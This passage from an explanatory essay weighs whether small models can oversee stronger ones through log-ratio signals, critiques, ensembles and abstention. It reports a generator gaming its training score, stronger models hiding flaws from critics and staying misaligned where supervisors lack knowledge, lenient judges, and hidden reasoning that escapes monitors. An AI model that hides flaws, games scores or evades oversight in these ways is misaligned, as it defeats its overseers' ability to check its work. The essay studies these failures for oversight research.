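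The experiments give some support to both views. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data, because it was learning its supervisor's mistakes. Yet on the language tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may be too easy, because their models' pretraining data included a great deal of human-level work, while no such examples would exist for abilities beyond any person's.

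### Training on what the small model learned

The best evidence for weak supervision comes from 2026 work on methods that use a reference pair's log-ratio as a training signal. Unlike proxy-tuning, these methods change the generator's weights.

In *on-policy distillation*, the generator writes a response and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of a teacher. This works badly when the teacher is the weaker model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. The larger model was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 56.7 on AIME 2024. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning had raised its score from 28.5 to 51.3. Imitating this teacher lowered the larger model's score to about 50. Training the larger model instead on the change that reinforcement learning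 had made to the teacher raised its score to 63.1.

The second method looks for the generator that maximises

average of ln(small tuned probability / small untuned probability) − α × KL(generator, original generator)

where the average is over responses that the generator writes. This is the reward-and-penalty problem behind proxy-tuning, with the log-ratio as the reward, so the solution has a familiar form:

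new probability = original generator's probability × (small tuned / small untuned)^(1/α), rescaled

It is the proxy-tuning formula for whole responses, with a guidance strength of 1/α. The small models no longer have to run after training, because the result is stored in the weights. In practice, Feng and colleagues reward each token only for its own log-ratio, ignoring its effect on later tokens, and consider only the generator's most probable tokens, so their method approximates the whole-response formula, as proxy-tuning does.

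| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The last two models improved even though both were already better than the teacher. The transfer also took little compute. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 320 hours on 32 processors for the 7B model and 160 hours for the 1.5B one. Transferring the small model's gains then took about four hours on eight processors.

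*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the proxy-tuned distribution as the teacher. Training minimises the generator's KL divergence from the teacher at each token of the generator's own text.

Their generator, Qwen3 8B, averaged 17.0 on four mathematics contests. Its average rose to 51.8 with a 4B model before and after reinforcement learning as the reference pair. The small tuned model scored 48.8, and imitating it brought the generator to 46.5. The combination therefore beat the small tuned model in mathematics, which it often failed to do in proxy-tuning. In programming, the combination scored slightly lower than the small tuned model, 60.9 to 61.5.

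They also tried a pair in which neither model had special training for the task. Subtracting a 0.6B model, which averaged 1.7 on the contests, from a 4B model, which averaged 14.9, raised the generator's average from 17.0 to 23.0. The gain in programming was only 1.2 points. Both models in the pair were weaker than the generator they improved. This pair isolates the effect of size, as contrastive decoding does.

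The two weak models may have drawn out ability that the stronger generator already had, rather than teaching it something new. The generator ran with its reasoning mode switched off, and its average score on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 23.6 before training to 29.5 after. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model solved 71.7% of those problems with reasoning switched on. Drawing out existing ability is valuable for steering, but it doesn't require the weak models to recognise a good solution.

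### When the signal holds

The log-ratio is informative only on text where the small models' likelihoods are reliable. Feng and colleagues got the best results by training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response. Training on 6,000 moved Qwen3 1.7B further toward the small tuned model but gave a lower average on the two AIME contests (45.6 versus 48.8). The researchers attribute the lower score to the small models becoming less reliable late in a long response, where the text is increasingly unlike what those models would write.

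The penalty α matters for a similar reason. If it is too small, the generator can drift towards text to which both small models assign very low probability, where their log-ratio is unreliable. A penalty that is too large stops the generator from following the small model's change. The best value differed between pairs of models, and in some runs a higher reward coincided with lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training, raising it by 1% when the average reward is positive and lowering it by 1% when it is negative.

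Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give the log-ratio a smaller role. Their training signal comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether answers are correct. At each token, they calculate how the verifier's reward would change the generator's logits. They multiply by up to 1.5 the part of this change that lies along the direction in which training moved the small model, and leave the rest unchanged. If the verifier's signal is zero, the small models have no effect.

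The next table compares these methods for a 4B teacher and an 8B generator on a mathematics contest and two kinds of puzzle. Scores for trained generators are averages over five points during training.

| Model or training method | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | String Manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Generator before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
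| Verifier alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 45.4 |
| Imitating the small tuned model | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| Feng and colleagues' log-ratio reward | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| Yu and colleagues' steered teacher | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| Verifier, rescaled by the small pair | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 60.8 |

Using the log-ratio as the whole reward gave a lower average than the small tuned model or the verifier alone. The comparison may be unfair to the two rival methods, because Park and colleagues took their settings from the original papers and both methods are sensitive to settings. Still, the small pair helped most when something other than the pair judged which answers were right. On Knights and Knaves, a teacher that solved only 29% of the puzzles helped the generator reach about 88%.

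This success doesn't carry over to oversight. A verifier exists only where answers can be checked. When the verifier rewards a change that goes against the small pair's preference, Park and colleagues' method strengthens that change too, so the small pair can't block it. The pair's influence also shrank during training, as the generator's improvements became less related to what the small model had learned.

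The same experiments exposed a length bias. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the small model wrote much shorter responses after reinforcement learning, so its log-ratio strongly favored short responses. The generator quickly began writing shorter responses too, and its accuracy stalled at 52.5%, below what the verifier achieved alone. Park and colleagues then replaced the untuned half of the pair with a version from 30 steps into training, after the responses had already become shorter, and accuracy reached 89.5%. A log-ratio contains everything that training changed, including side effects. The researchers could detect this side effect because they knew the correct answers. The method also transfers harmful training as readily as good training.

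### Steps the weak model cannot follow

A weaker overseer has to judge reasoning that it could not have produced. In one AIME solution that Park and colleagues examined, the generator was about to write the correct total, 2016, directly. The small pair's log-ratio instead favoured a digit that led to 2016 through an intermediate sum, 252 + 504 = 756. Both routes were correct, but the direct one skipped a step that the small model had learned to write out. An overseer that rejected tokens with low log-ratios would have rejected the valid direct route. An invalid leap could receive the same low score, so a person couldn't tell from the score alone whether the generator had made an error or validly skipped a step.

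Jin and colleagues require less of the weak model. It reads the stronger model's answer and writes a critique, and the stronger model then revises its answer. The critic doesn't need to know the solution, since it can simply point out a missing condition or a case that needs checking. With a 1.7B critic that solved only 40.0% of the AIME problems itself, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

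Some of the benefit may come from revision itself. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a 14B model produced at least one correct response in 16 attempts on 77.8% of prompts. With critiques from a 3.8B model, this rose to 90.8%. It still rose to 88.0% when Jin and colleagues deliberately reused a critique that had made a correct answer wrong, wherever they could find one. On graduate-level science questions, however, such critiques eliminated the entire gain. The experiments never had the stronger model revise without a critique, so they can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of the critique.

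Critique also depends on the stronger model's cooperation. A vague hint can help the model find an honest mistake, but if it is concealing a flaw, it can revise the wording and keep the flaw. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models behaved as their weak supervisors wanted on subjects the supervisors knew, but remained misaligned on subjects they didn't.

### Harm made of ordinary tokens

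A text can be harmful even if each of its tokens is unremarkable on its own. A program might leak data because of how two harmless functions interact, or a report might mislead through what it leaves out. Gates that respond to a single surprising token would not activate in either case.

Adding up log-ratios over the whole text can help in principle. Suppose training made the small model slightly less likely to write each token of the harmful text, with an average log-ratio of −0.01, and that log-ratios in harmless text vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. After T tokens, the harmful text's total has shifted down by about 0.01 × T, while the standard deviation of the total is only 0.3 × √T. At 1,000 tokens, the shift is 10 and the standard deviation is 9.5, so harmful and harmless text can't be told apart reliably. At 10,000 tokens, the shift is 100 and the standard deviation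 is 30, so the harmful text would usually stand out.

The calculation assumes that errors at different tokens are independent and average out, but a constant bias does not. If an unfamiliar style also lowers the log-ratio by 0.01 per token, harmless text in that style looks exactly as suspicious as the harmful text. More seriously, the small model's likelihoods have to respond to the harm. If the model doesn't connect the two functions, the average shift is zero, and a longer text doesn't help. This is likely to be the normal case in a million lines of complicated code, which is Burns and colleagues' example of work that people could not supervise.

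### Optimising against the score

Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts already favours those that the score overrates. Training favours them much more strongly, because the generator can change what it writes until the score rises. In the experiments above, this happened without any intention to deceive. The generator shortened its responses because the small pair scored short ones higher, and in some of Feng and colleagues' runs the reward and the accuracy moved in opposite directions. In both cases the researchers had correct answers to compare with.

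A generator can also raise its score by changing its wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* showed in paraphrasing experiments that a log-ratio can favour a worse response in more familiar words. A generator optimised for this score could find such phrasings by trial and error. A strong penalty for departing from the original generator slows this down, but it also limits improvement.

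### Do the models share their mistakes?

A weak overseer is useful only if it is right in some of the cases where the stronger model is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike models' mistakes are:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term accounts for accuracy, since two very accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models shared more errors, as did models with the same developer or base architecture.

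Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges were lenient towards models like themselves. Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. The link between similarity and leniency remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

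Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model also gained more from weak supervision when its mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. However, the supervisors were weak only in size, because training on correct labels had made them 4.1 points more accurate than the stronger models were at the start.

Results for newer models are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

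That low figure is encouraging for weak overseers, but a model can have unusual errors simply because it has many. The small models were right 66% of the time. If e₁ and e₂ are two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation, then

probability that both are wrong = e₁ × e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose a model that is right 92% of the time makes these choices, and a second model raises an alarm whenever it disagrees. The formula gives roughly the following results.

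| Second model | Errors caught | Choices flagged | Flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model (66% accurate, ρ = 0.07) | 55% | 35% | 13% |
| Another leading model (92% accurate, ρ = 0.56) | 40% | 6% | 50% |

The small model catches more errors, but raises nearly seven false alarms for each error it catches. Flagging 35% of choices at random would catch 35% of the errors, so the small model does only modestly better than chance. A log-ratio may do better or worse than these verdicts, since none of these studies measured whether its errors coincide with the generator's.

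Because the two models need a shared vocabulary, it is also easier to use a reference model from the generator's own family. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found no such gap among leading models, where the correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. A reference model from a different family may therefore help, but it could still make the same mistakes as the generator.

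### Alarms, panels and abstention

One reply to these objections is to give the weak model less power. Developers could use its score to select responses for review by a person or a more resource-intensive check, rather than to change the text. False alarms would then waste time but not damage the output, and the log-ratio would only need to be better than chance for a fixed number of checks to find more problems. The generator would also be under no direct pressure to raise the score, as long as nobody used the alarms as a training signal. The alarm would still miss problems beyond the weak model's abilities, and people would have to be able to judge the cases it flags.

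Another reply is to use several reference models, as consensus sampling does with whole outputs. How much this adds depends on the correlation between their errors. For n models with an average correlation of ρ,

effective number of independent models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

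When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of models doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. On general comparisons, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On safety comparisons, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. This is some of the best evidence that weaker models can contribute to oversight, but with only 300 safety comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

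Abstention, the third option, would let the weak model act only where it is likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats identifying which of the weak model's labels to trust as the central problem of weak-to-strong training. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do much more damage on unfamiliar data. The weak model's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to trust it, and methods such as BlendIn, which weight a guide model by its confidence, let its confident errors through. Jin and colleagues use a stricter filter when they train on critiques, keeping a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct, but this again requires knowing the correct answer. A rule for when to trust the weak model can be learned on tasks with known answers, but its reliability on work that nobody can check remains an assumption.

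### Who could run such a scheme

Most outsiders couldn't run the token-level version on the leading closed models, which return few log probabilities or none. Some of OpenAI's smaller models provide them, but only with reasoning switched off. Outsiders can still use their own reference pair to score a closed model's finished text.

Hidden reasoning makes such scores less informative. If a model works through a long calculation out of view and returns only "17", that answer may be nearly certain given the calculation, but a small model that sees only the question has little basis for expecting it. The small model may therefore give the answer a low probability even if it is correct. The reference pair also can't score anything that appears only in the reasoning, such as a decision not to mention a problem in the answer.

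Switching reasoning off to obtain log probabilities doesn't solve this, because it changes the system being examined. Qwen3 8B, for example, scores about 24% without reasoning and 72% with it. An overseer that had checked the model only without reasoning would know little about what it can do with reasoning.

The developers of closed models have the logits and the full reasoning, so they could run any of these methods. The added computation is modest. In Park and colleagues' experiments, running two small models during training added 11.9% to the total time. But Feng and colleagues' results on longer responses suggest that a small model is most likely to lose track in the reasoning. Anyone outside the company would have to rely on the developer's account of what the small model had flagged.
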